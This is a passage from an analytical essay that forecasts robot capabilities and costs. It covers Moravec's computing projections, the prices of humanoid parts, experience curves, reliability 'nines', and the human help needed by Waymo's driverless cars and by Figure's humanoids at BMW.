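Moravec based his projection on a doubling time that had shrunk from two years before 1980 to eighteen months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. The one-year pace did not last. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that computing per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years, but had slowed to a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years in the last six to eight.

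Performance per dollar has since grown faster with AI chips. Epoch AI finds that it rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. These figures are for chips in data centres, and the trend may differ for robot computers.

In 2026 NVIDIA raised the price of the Thor kit by 57% and of its older AGX Orin kit by 75% without changing the hardware, so an operation on Thor now costs more than it did at launch. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reports that the company gave no reason and that industry observers blame scarce and expensive memory. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that data-centre buyers will also pay over 15% more for systems shipped from early 2027.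 If memory is the cause, this is a problem for Moravec's method, because robot computers fall furthest short of his estimate for the brain in memory.

If computing per dollar grew 49% a year, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much computing in 2036 as in 2026, and about 2,900 times as much in 2046. At the slowest rate that AI Impacts found, it would buy 4 times as much in 2036 and 18 times as much in 2046. A computer as fast as Thor might therefore cost about $100 in 2036 at the faster rate, which would be low enough for small, cheap robots, or about $1,300 at the slower rate, which would be too much for them.

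### Computing without the skill

Moravec predicted that more computing would eventually give robots human-level abilities. In Scientific American in 2008, he wrote that if he was wrong, people would find specific skills that robots still lacked even when their computers matched a whole brain. Computers have now reached that raw speed, but no robot can reliably tidy an unfamiliar bedroom.

A defender of Moravec's argument can reply that the brain estimate was too low, since on Sandberg's highest figure Thor has only about 5% of a brain's computing power. But a robot doesn't have to carry its computer. Stanford and the research institute SRI were steering robots by radio from mainframes around 1970, and a laboratory today can connect a robot to a data centre with thousands of times Thor's power. If a shortage of computing power while the robot is working were the main obstacle, such robots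 should handle objects about as well as people do. They don't, although the delay in the connection and the slowness of very large models may explain part of the gap.

Even the gain in speed from a better chip is smaller than the gain in rated computing power. NVIDIA rates Thor at up to 7.5 times the computing power of AGX Orin, but the company's own robot-control model, GR00T N1.5, runs only 2.7 times as fast on Thor.

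Robots compare even worse with insects. At Moravec's rate, a bee's brain does 50 MIPS, and Thor does about ten million times as many operations per second. Yet a bee can fly kilometres to a flower, land on it in the wind and find its way home. In January 2025 Kevin Chen's laboratory at MIT reported that a flapping-wing robot lighter than a paperclip, powered through a wire, had hovered for about 1,000 seconds, more than a hundred times as long as earlier robots of its kind. The main thing such robots lack is a light enough source of energy, and Thor would add at least 40 watts to the power they need.

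Some insect skills need hardly any computing. *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (2024), by Tom van Dijk and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, describes a 56-gram drone that retraces routes of up to 100 metres. The drone estimates its own movement and corrects its position on the way home using a few heavily compressed pictures of its surroundings, spaced as far apart as the accuracy of that estimate allows. The whole route takes up less than two kilobytes. Counting MIPS would not have predicted this skill, because it depends on an efficient method that the drone's designers found.

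In 1998, the economist Hanson challenged the link between computing power and skill. He argued that if the power of researchers' computers set the pace of AI, a government could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. He also noted that Moravec's examples of steady progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that researchers already thought were short of computing power. Other researchers worked on problems where they lacked knowledge, and faster chips would not necessarily help them.

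Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers each start with a 100 MIPS computer, and computing per dollar doubles every year. Human-level AI takes 100 million MIPS, so they succeed in year 20. Dismissing half of them and spending the savings on computers makes the hardware ready in year 19. Keeping only ten, with a $10 million machine each, makes it ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, in effect conceding that progress takes experiments as well as computing power.

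The software did come, but not in the order Moravec predicted. He expected reptile-level robots to follow fixed programs, small-mammal-level robots to learn from reward and punishment, monkey-level robots to rehearse tasks in simulation, and human-level robots to reason. Robots in 2026 learn from rewards, train in simulation and follow instructions in ordinary words, but they still can't be trusted with the chores he expected reptile-level robots to do. Moravec was more accurate about where the learning would happen. In 1998 he expected large computers at the factory to do the training and then copy the results into robots with modest processors, which is roughly how companies now make robot foundation models.

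### Moravec's paradox

Reasoning is easier for computers than seeing and moving, although the reverse is true for people. This is called Moravec's paradox. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as a first-year student. When researchers attached cameras and arms to the same kind of computer, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 a desk-sized computer could play chess as well as a grandmaster, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

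Moravec's explanation was that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have evolved to do these things extremely well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it in absolute terms. In 1991 he estimated that an average computer was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Computers seemed close to human intelligence because people were judging them by tasks that humans do poorly.

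AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, while robots still struggle to make a salad. Forecasters can therefore infer little about how soon a robot will do a task from how much effort it takes a person.

The evolutionary explanation is less useful for ranking physical skills. A humanoid has already beaten the human half-marathon record, even though running is far older than folding clothes or wiring a computer and so should be among the last skills robots acquire. Computers also now recognise faces and voices well, and those skills are ancient too. A skill's age seems to be a worse guide than how much training data engineers can collect, how accurately they can simulate the task and how large an error the task tolerates.

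### Brooks's insects

Moravec wanted enough computing power for a robot to build a detailed map of its surroundings and plan its route on it. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, who later predicted dates for mouse-level and dog-level machines, drew a different lesson from insects. He noticed how much they achieve with very little computing, and he built robots that kept no map. These robots ran several simple behaviours at the same time, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading towards something of interest. The more ambitious behaviours could override the basic ones.

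The best known of these robots was Genghis, a six-legged machine weighing about a kilogram that Brooks's group built in the late 1980s. Small control units lifted and swung each leg in response to sensors and to one another, and the gait emerged from their interaction rather than from a central program. Genghis could scramble over rough ground and follow people by their body heat.

In *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (1989), Brooks and Anita Flynn proposed sending many small robots of this kind to other planets in place of one large rover. If a cheap robot succeeds 70% of the time and failures are independent, at least one of three robots will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3^3), so a buyer may do better with three cheap robots than with one expensive machine. This approach fails when the robots share a weakness or when a failure breaks something.

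Moravec remarked in 2000 that insects routinely take lethal risks, and that moths that steer by the moon can get trapped by a streetlight. But his customers rejected robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then drove into a corner or fell down the stairs. They would forgive a mistake only if it came after about six months. By that standard, customers would not buy a robot as good as an insect for most jobs.

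Floor cleaning was an exception, because a missed patch does little harm. The Roomba, from the company that Brooks co-founded, went on sale in 2002, and by 2003 Moravec had noted its $200 price and apparent success. In 2008 he called it "a simple beast" that moved at random and got trapped in clutter. His own company, Seegrid, made warehouse vehicles that built three-dimensional maps, and it had sold its first dozen by late 2007. Brooks was right about what would sell first, but Moravec had predicted in 2000 that home vacuums would learn to map a house and plan their own routes. Many now do, because computing has become cheap enough, though neither approach produced a robot that could put away the laundry.

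### What the animal names are still good for

"Insect-like" is a reasonable name for a type of robot if it describes behaviour rather than processing speed in MIPS. Such a robot is small and cheap, has a few fixed skills, learns little, and does a job in which an occasional failure does almost no harm. Robot vacuums fit this description. Among the other jobs such robots might do by 2036, inspection or monitoring in large numbers looks more promising than anything that involves handling an owner's belongings.

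"Near-human" is harder to make precise, because robots are improving unevenly. A forecaster who uses the term should list the human tasks it covers and state what share of them a robot must do in unfamiliar places, as quickly and reliably as a person.

Forecasters would do better not to use mice and monkeys as benchmarks for robots. A mouse can climb a curtain, squeeze under a door and raise a litter, but hardly any buyer wants a robot that does those things. A forecast of mouse-level robots by 2036 also leaves open whether they will be able to do useful tasks such as picking up a sock.

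## How far robot prices can fall

Moravec based his forecasts on the price of computers. But according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, a computer makes up only 10% to 15% of a humanoid's bill of materials, the total cost of its parts before assembly, overheads and profit. Even a free computer would therefore cut that total by at most 15%. Most of the rest pays for motors, gears and other moving parts, so a price forecast depends on how much cheaper those can become.

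### What the parts cost

McKinsey estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of that cost, sensors for 10% to 20%, and the structure and the battery for 5% to 10% each. A joint's actuator usually combines a motor with a reducer, a precision gearbox that reduces speed to increase turning force. Where a joint needs strong force in a straight line, as an ankle may, designers can use a motor-driven screw instead. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its hands.

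McKinsey mostly counts hands under actuators and sensors, which hides how expensive they are. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) prices them separately and finds that they cost more than any other single item. The most advanced five-fingered hands have about 24 independent movements and cost over $70,000. Reducers, motors and bearings are the other main expense, and the battery is a small one. These are 2026 prices for a European company buying small quantities, so mass production should lower them.

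Cheaper parts already exist, but they don't necessarily make any useful task cheaper. The cheapest motors and reducers can move a demonstration robot, but Bezold and colleagues judge them inadequate for real work, and high-quality versions cost up to ten times as much. Cheaper hands typically wear out too soon for factory use.

Unitree's costs are far below McKinsey's range. Its gross margin on humanoids was 62.9% in the first three quarters of 2025, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* At that margin, a $13,500 G1 costs about $5,000 to make. This is partly because Unitree makes its own motors, reducers and hands. Purchased parts are only 14% to 18% of its costs, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. It also helps that the G1 is only a mid-sized robot. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first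 half of 2026 for 590 million yuan, or over $90,000 each, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half*.

Unitree's margin is large enough that it could cut prices a long way without lowering its costs. At a 30% margin, about what UBTECH earns, it could sell the G1 for around $7,200. In June 2026 it cut the starting price of its compact R1 humanoid by a quarter, to 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). But a company can lower prices this way only until its margin is gone, and it also needs that margin to pay for research.

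### Experience curves

For longer forecasts, analysts often use an experience curve, the rule of thumb that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That percentage is the learning rate. If a robot costs C₀ after makers have built x₀ of them, it will cost C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b) after they have built x, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). Theodore Wright, the engineer who introduced the idea, found a learning rate of 20% for aircraft, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021).

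Companies had built roughly 30,000 humanoids by the spring of 2026. Going from 30,000 to 30 million takes about ten doublings. At a learning rate of 10%, that would bring a $20,000 robot down to about $7,000 (20,000 × 0.9^10). At 15% it would cost about $3,900, and at 20% about $2,100.

The date depends on how fast output grows. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) includes a projection of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030. If that growth of about 70% a year continued, cumulative production would reach 30 million around the end of 2036. If output stayed at 500,000 a year after 2030, the total by the end of 2036 would be about 4 million, which is only seven doublings. At a 15% learning rate, the robot would still cost $6,400. Each doubling also takes more robots and saves less money than the one before. The eleventh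 would take another 30 million robots and save less than $600.

Even 15% may be too high for precision parts. Engineers planning the International Linear Collider, a proposed particle accelerator, expected its components to get 5% to 15% cheaper with each doubling. In *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013), they assumed 5% for any component that had neither its own manufacturing study nor a supplier's quote. At that rate, ten doublings would bring the $20,000 robot down only to $12,000.

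Some parts will also go through far fewer doublings than the robot. Denain and Rivière calculate that a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes, so camera makers would learn almost nothing from the extra orders. Batteries, chips and ordinary motors are similar, because car and electronics makers already buy them in huge numbers. Suppose such parts make up half the cost of the $20,000 robot and go through two doublings while the other half goes through ten. With a 20% learning rate for both halves, the robot would cost about $7,500 instead of $2,100.

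A more basic problem is that the curve only applies to products already on the market. Before a product goes on sale, its costs can even rise. Companies already sell humanoid bodies, but none sells a humanoid that does chores reliably, so nobody knows what price its curve will start from. If it needs the best hands available today, the starting price is well above $20,000.

### What happened to arms and quadrupeds

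After inflation, the average price of industrial robot arms was 46% lower in 2004 than in 1990, a fall of about 4% a year, according to UN and industry figures in *Robot investments surge to record levels* (2005). The arms also got better, and the average time between failures more than tripled. Statisticians estimated that a robot with the performance of a 1990 model cost less than a quarter as much by 2004, a fall of over 9% a year.

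*Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017), from the investment company ARK, later forecast arm prices using an experience curve with a learning rate of about 50%. It predicted that by 2025 an arm would cost less than $11,000 and companies would sell 3.4 million a year. ARK's starting price was $31,000 in 2015, according to Asian Robotics Review.

Factories installed just over 600,000 arms in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The average price seems hardly to have changed since 2015, before adjusting for inflation. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* puts the value of a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 for each of the roughly 540,000 arms installed in 2024. US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2015 and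 2024, so arms became about a quarter cheaper in real terms, or 3% a year. The Boston Consulting Group had forecast a price of about $24,000, which Korus called far too conservative. The actual figure was about $23,000 in 2015 dollars.

This average covers a changing mix of robots, so the price of any one model may have fallen faster. Improvements in quality probably don't make ARK's forecast accurate, though, because VoxEU's *Measuring robot quality* reports that the quality of robots in Japan improved more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s, by about three percentage points a year.

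The learning rate for robot arms was not especially low. If cumulative production doubled or tripled between 2015 and 2024, a real price fall of a quarter works out to 16% to 24% per doubling. Prices fell slowly mainly because the industry had already built millions of arms, so doubling that total takes years.

The 90% price gap between Chinese quadrupeds and Boston Dynamics' is a poor measure of learning because it compares different machines from different companies. Unitree's accounts are a better measure. Its cost per quadruped fell by 46%, from 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 in the first three quarters of 2025, Yicai Global reports. Unitree sold 2,403 quadrupeds in 2022, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, and another 33,294 over the next three years, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*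 (2026). If we ignore sales before 2022, that is almost four doublings of cumulative sales, which gives a learning rate of about 15%. If Unitree had sold 5,000 before 2022, the rate would be about 22%. A shift towards smaller models could account for part of the fall in cost. The average selling price fell less, by about 30%.

Changes in the mix of models distort the figures for humanoids even more. *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026), from the think tank RethinkX, cites a leading manufacturer whose average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. These numbers match Unitree's. In 2023 Unitree sold five humanoids, all of them the full-size H1, and the following year it launched the smaller and much cheaper G1.

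### How fast production could grow

The number of times cumulative production doubles matters as much as the learning rate, and it varies widely between types of robot. Denain and Rivière estimated output and growth for five types. The last column of the table extends each trend by ten years. If output grows at a steady rate, cumulative production doubles about as often as output does.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Time to double (2022–2025 trend) | Doublings in ten years if the trend continued |
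|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months | 20 |
| Quadrupeds | About 81,000 | 10 months | 12 |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years | 1.2 |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuums) | About 33 million | 3.5 years | 2.9 |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years | 3.6 |

At a 15% learning rate, wheeled robots would be about 37% cheaper in ten years and arms about 18% cheaper. Humanoid shipments can't keep doubling about every six months for that long, because twenty doublings would mean nearly 17 billion humanoids a year. But they did keep up that pace into 2026. According to TechNode, shipments in the first half of the year were almost four times those of a year earlier.

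Reducers will probably run short first. A humanoid of fairly simple design needs six planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would limit it to 1.25 million. Robots with dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers.

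Suppliers can raise these limits. Reducers must be made to micrometre tolerances but don't need clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think output will at least quadruple by 2030. McKinsey also expects bottlenecks in roller screws and motor magnets, and China has about 90% of the world's capacity for processing those magnets. If orders for humanoids grew faster than the supply of these parts, prices could rise for a few years even while cumulative production kept doubling.

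That could happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier jumps in demand to see how quickly factories might respond. The table gives the factor by which output grew per year before and after each jump.

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
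| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the growth factor rose to 1.4 to 2.2 times its previous level. They then suppose a similar jump at the end of 2027, when humanoid output might be 200,000 a year. Three years of growth at the faster rates would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

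Denain and Rivière's estimates from factories and parts are lower. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries, and reducer makers would have to expand at the same time. They therefore consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. For quadrupeds, which are simpler, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million. If output reached 5 to 10 million humanoids a year and then stopped growing, cumulative production would still pass 30 million by about 2033 to 2035.

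### Error bands

An experience curve gives one price for each set of assumptions, without showing how wrong it might be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives error bands by treating the logarithm of a price as a random walk with drift. Each year the log price changes by a constant trend plus a random shock with standard deviation K, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of past changes and extends it τ years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is K²(τ + τ²/m). The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

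Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year, with a volatility (K) of 0.15. For a robot with the same volatility and ten years of price data, the 95% band extends a factor of about 3.7 above and below the median after ten years, and 9.7 after twenty. If its price also followed the solar trend, a $20,000 robot would have a median price of about $7,400 after ten years, with a band from $2,000 to $27,000 and about a 7% chance of costing more than it does today. After twenty years, the median would be $2,700, with a band from $280 to $26,000.

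Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making thousands of forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only prices from before the forecast date. The squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to cluster. Their corrected formula widens the solar-like robot's band to a factor of about 5.7 at ten years and 21 at twenty. Humanoids have had market prices for only about three years, and with m = 3 even the simple formula gives factors of about 7 at ten years and 38 at twenty.

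The method may also slightly overestimate how fast prices fall. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. Among the rest, prices tended to fall a little more slowly over long periods than predicted. Rates also differed between technologies. Transistors got about 40% cheaper a year, American cars about 8% and electric cookers about 2%. Apart from its computer, a humanoid is more like a car than a transistor.

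### Close to zero, or a quarter of today's price

RethinkX expects robot prices to fall much further than the price history of industrial arms suggests. Its research director, Adam Dorr, says that robots will cost "far less than $10,000" once robots build all the robots. RethinkX forecasts that an hour of robot labour will cost less than 10 cents before 2045 and that the cost will keep falling towards zero.

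Rodney Brooks argues that the prices of mechanical parts can't fall the way chip prices did. Chips became cheap as engineers shrank them, but a robot arm can shrink only so far and still be strong enough to lift real loads. In a May 2025 essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, Brooks guessed that today's machines might be about four times larger than they need to be, which would allow prices to fall to perhaps a quarter of what they are now.

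For a $20,000 robot, these two forecasts are close in dollar terms. RethinkX assumes that a robot works 22 hours a day for five years, or about 40,000 hours, so 10 cents an hour means a lifetime cost of about $4,000. A fourfold fall in price gives $5,000. The gap is much wider for robots built for heavy work, because a fourfold fall would still leave UBTECH's full-size humanoids at about $23,000.

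Brooks's number is more convincing than his argument from size. A small robot hand can cost $70,000 because it is complicated and few people buy one. Mass production can lower that cost without making the hand smaller. Cars give a rough idea of how far prices could fall. A 1,500-kilogram car that sells for $30,000 costs $20 a kilogram, and at that rate a 60-kilogram humanoid would cost $1,200. A humanoid has far more precision parts per kilogram than a car, so its price would probably stay well above that.

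The history of industrial arms supports Brooks's number better than his argument does. Korus reported that arm prices had halved in the decade to 2017. Combined with the falls before and after, that suggests arms became very roughly five times cheaper between 1990 and 2024, without counting improvements in quality. Humanoid prices could fall that far sooner because so few humanoids have been built that cumulative production can double quickly. If a given humanoid body gets 15% cheaper with each doubling, seven to ten doublings would make it three to five times cheaper, which is a reasonable central guess for 2036. This estimate applies to a body that makers already know how to build, and they may have to add better hands and more durable joints before the robot can do the work.

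## Reliability and the cost of an hour of robot work

A robot's price is a poor guide to what its work costs. RethinkX calculates that a $10,000 robot working 22 hours a day for five years supplies labour at about 25 cents an hour, before electricity and maintenance. But it also reports that renting a robot today costs roughly $10 to $30 an hour. Today's robots cost more than $10,000 and rental companies need a margin, which explains only part of the gap. The 25-cent figure also excludes the cost of any human help the robot needs, and it isn't adjusted for how much the robot gets done in an hour.

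### What an hour of work costs

A better unit is the human-equivalent hour, the amount of work a person does in an hour. Its cost is:

(P/H + m + s·w) / v

P is the robot's price and H is its lifetime in working hours. Energy and upkeep cost m per hour. A helper who earns w an hour spends a share s of each robot hour helping it. The robot works at v times a person's speed. The table uses RethinkX's 40,000-hour lifetime and a wage of $25 an hour, and sets m to zero.

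| Price | Speed relative to a person | Human help | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Equal | None | $0.25 |
| $10,000 | A quarter | None | $1 |
| $10,000 | A quarter | One person per five robots | $21 |
| $100,000 | A quarter | One person per five robots | $30 |
| $10,000 | A quarter | One person per hundred robots | $2 |
| $100,000 | A quarter | One person per hundred robots | $11 |

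With one helper for every five robots, a tenfold increase in the robot's price raises the cost of its work by less than half. Giving each helper a hundred robots instead of five cuts the cost of the cheaper robot's work by 90%. Slow robots cost more to help, because a robot working at a quarter of human speed needs four hours of help to do one hour of human work. Once robots rarely need help, their purchase price has a large effect on the cost of the work.

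Leaving out m makes little difference here. If a robot draws 500 watts at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour and its repairs each year cost a tenth of its price, m is about 20 cents an hour for the $10,000 model. Including it would raise the $21 figure to about $22.

RethinkX expects the cost of robot labour to fall below $1 an hour before 2035 and to 10 cents an hour before 2045. A $10,000 robot that works as fast as a person would meet the $1 forecast only if one helper could cover more than 33 robots. The 10-cent forecast would require one helper to cover more than 250, even if the robots were free. These forecasts therefore depend on reliability at least as much as on manufacturing. RethinkX acknowledges that early robots are less reliable and wear out sooner, and that downtime, software and integration add to the cost.

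### How small errors add up

How much help a robot needs depends on how often it fails and how long each failure takes to fix. Errors compound over the steps of a job. If errors are independent, a robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will put away twenty things in an untidy room without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Salvador reported that Figure had a 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes, which would correspond to about 97% per step if each task had 20 equally difficult steps.

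The next table estimates how much these failures cost. It assumes that a $10,000 robot works at a quarter of human speed and does one 20-step job an hour, and that a helper paid $25 an hour spends five minutes fixing each failed step.

| Success per step | Jobs finished without a mistake | Robots per helper | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 12 | $9.30 |
| 99% | 82% | 60 | $2.70 |
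| 99.9% | 98% | 600 | $1.20 |

Raising reliability from 95% to 99% saves more than $6 an hour, while going from 99% to 99.9% saves only $1.50. A robot can be worth using without being extremely reliable if a failure takes up only a few minutes of someone's time, but it needs to be much more reliable when a failure can injure someone or stop a production line.

Assuming that steps fail independently is pessimistic, because failures often cluster. A robot that can't see glass, for example, may fail with every glass in one kitchen and make no mistakes in a kitchen that has none. For the same average success per step, clustering leaves more jobs free of mistakes. Retries also help. If a robot with 95% success per step notices every mistake and gets one more independent try, its success per step rises to 99.75%, and it finishes 95% of 20-step jobs. But a robot that can't see glass will probably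 fail on the second try as well.

### Why each nine takes so long

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* says that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each further nine. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described faster progress in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that every nine takes the same amount of work and that his team got through two or three in five years.

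For a skill that works 90% of the time today, Karpathy's pace would bring 99.9% in about three to five years. Brooks's rule is much slower. Counted from Physical Intelligence's 2025 demonstration, reliability at tidying bedrooms would reach 99.9% in 2035 at the earliest and 99.99% in 2045. Neither man was reporting measurements, and Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines his team had achieved. Brooks's rule also includes the time it takes to make a product cheap.

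Reliability gets harder to improve as it rises, partly because rare failures are hard to find. At a 90% success rate, engineers see a failure in every ten attempts, and fixing a few common causes may remove most of them. At 99.9%, they see one in a thousand, and the remaining failures probably have many unrelated causes. Testing also takes longer. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a company needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of testing, which has to start again after any major change to the software.

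A demonstration needs far less reliability. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten attempts without a mistake, so a company that films a few sessions will probably get a perfect one. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close.

A large fleet can shorten the testing, since a thousand robots can make 3,000 attempts in an afternoon. That is a good reason to expect future nines of reliability to come faster than Brooks's rule allows, at least for robots that companies sell in large numbers. Patel also suggested that driverless-car developers spent much of their decade on basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already provide. Karpathy only partly agreed, because those models still make many mistakes.

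### The people behind driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best evidence on how much human help a mature robot still needs. Brooks describes the staff behind Waymo's cars but not how much of their time each car takes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives some of the figures. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

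That is one agent for every 43 cars, but parked cars need little help. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, they drive about 267,000 hours a week, and the agents are on duty for about 11,800. So s is about 4%, or one agent for every 23 moving cars. That is 2.6 minutes of staff time per hour of driving, compared with at least 60 minutes for Tau's cleaning robots. At $25 an hour, the agents would cost about 73 cents a ride. The real figure is probably lower, because about half the agents work in the Philippines.

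Waymo says that these agents answer questions from the car, usually within seconds, and that the car can reject their advice. Waymo also told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that requests per mile have fallen and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Agents can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February they had done so only in training. Tesla's staff can take direct control at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, while Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that its staff cannot drive them remotely.

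*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of the companies would say how often their staff step in. The number of agents therefore has to stand in for an intervention rate, but it leaves out most of the people involved. Waymo's letter describes its agents as a relatively small portion of the staff supporting its fleet. Other workers vacuum the cars and plug them in (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If we count everyone, s could be several times 4%.

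Still, some companies have needed much more remote help. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, China long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, though it has since loosened the rule. At $25 an hour, one operator per three cars costs over $8 per car-hour, compared with about $1 for one per 23 cars.

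A robot can fail to work unaided without being dangerous. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. Much of this safety probably comes from the cars stopping to request help, which requires staff and causes delays. Remote staff also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

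### When every robot asks at once

Average staffing figures don't show what happens when many cars need help at the same time, as they did in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A power cut hit nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But they sometimes request confirmation from an agent, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. Stalled cars added to the gridlock. At least three of them got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

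Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. If 1,000 cars each need a 30-second answer at once, 70 agents take about seven minutes to answer them all, and by then many of the cars will have reached another dead traffic light. A company can hire enough agents for the worst hour, which raises s all year, or accept that its robots will sometimes stop at the same time. Household robots would have the same problem if a software update or a data centre failure left them all needing help at once.

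Stumpf reports that by October 2026 Waymo had grown to about 4,000 cars in 15 cities and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week. It reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of agents to cars, that fleet would need about 470 agents on duty, so a much smaller number would be good evidence that the cars had become more reliable. However, Brooks notes that Waymo cut back on freeway driving in May after several safety incidents, and that its cars caused hours-long traffic jams on July 4.

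More than a decade after Karpathy's perfect ride, Waymo still has roughly one remote agent on duty for every 23 moving cars. Driving is unusually demanding, since Patel puts the human standard at one mistake every 400,000 miles. But a household robot would have to handle many more kinds of tasks than a car does.

### Two robots at a car factory

Humanoids have much shorter working records. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes one of the best documented, an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in South Carolina. The robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots did the work, so each ran for about 625 hours on average. RethinkX's robot would work almost twelve times as many hours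 in the same period.

The factory's target was 84 seconds for each cycle of three parts. Figure's totals work out to about 150 seconds of running time per cycle, although that may include testing and waiting for the line. Figure aimed to load all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time, with no human intervention during a shift. A ten-hour shift at full speed has about 430 cycles, so a robot that just met the accuracy target would get about four of them wrong. Figure does not report how often people intervened, which is the most important input to the cost formula.

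The forearm broke down more often than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. It then retired all its Figure 02 robots. Early robots can become obsolete long before they wear out, which is a serious problem for any estimate that assumes a five-year life. At the Figure 03's price of $130,000, a robot retired after 625 hours would cost $208 an hour, not counting help or repairs. That is too high to base a forecast on, because the deployment was a pilot. BMW Group considered it a success and planned to use Figure 03 in logistics at the same plant.

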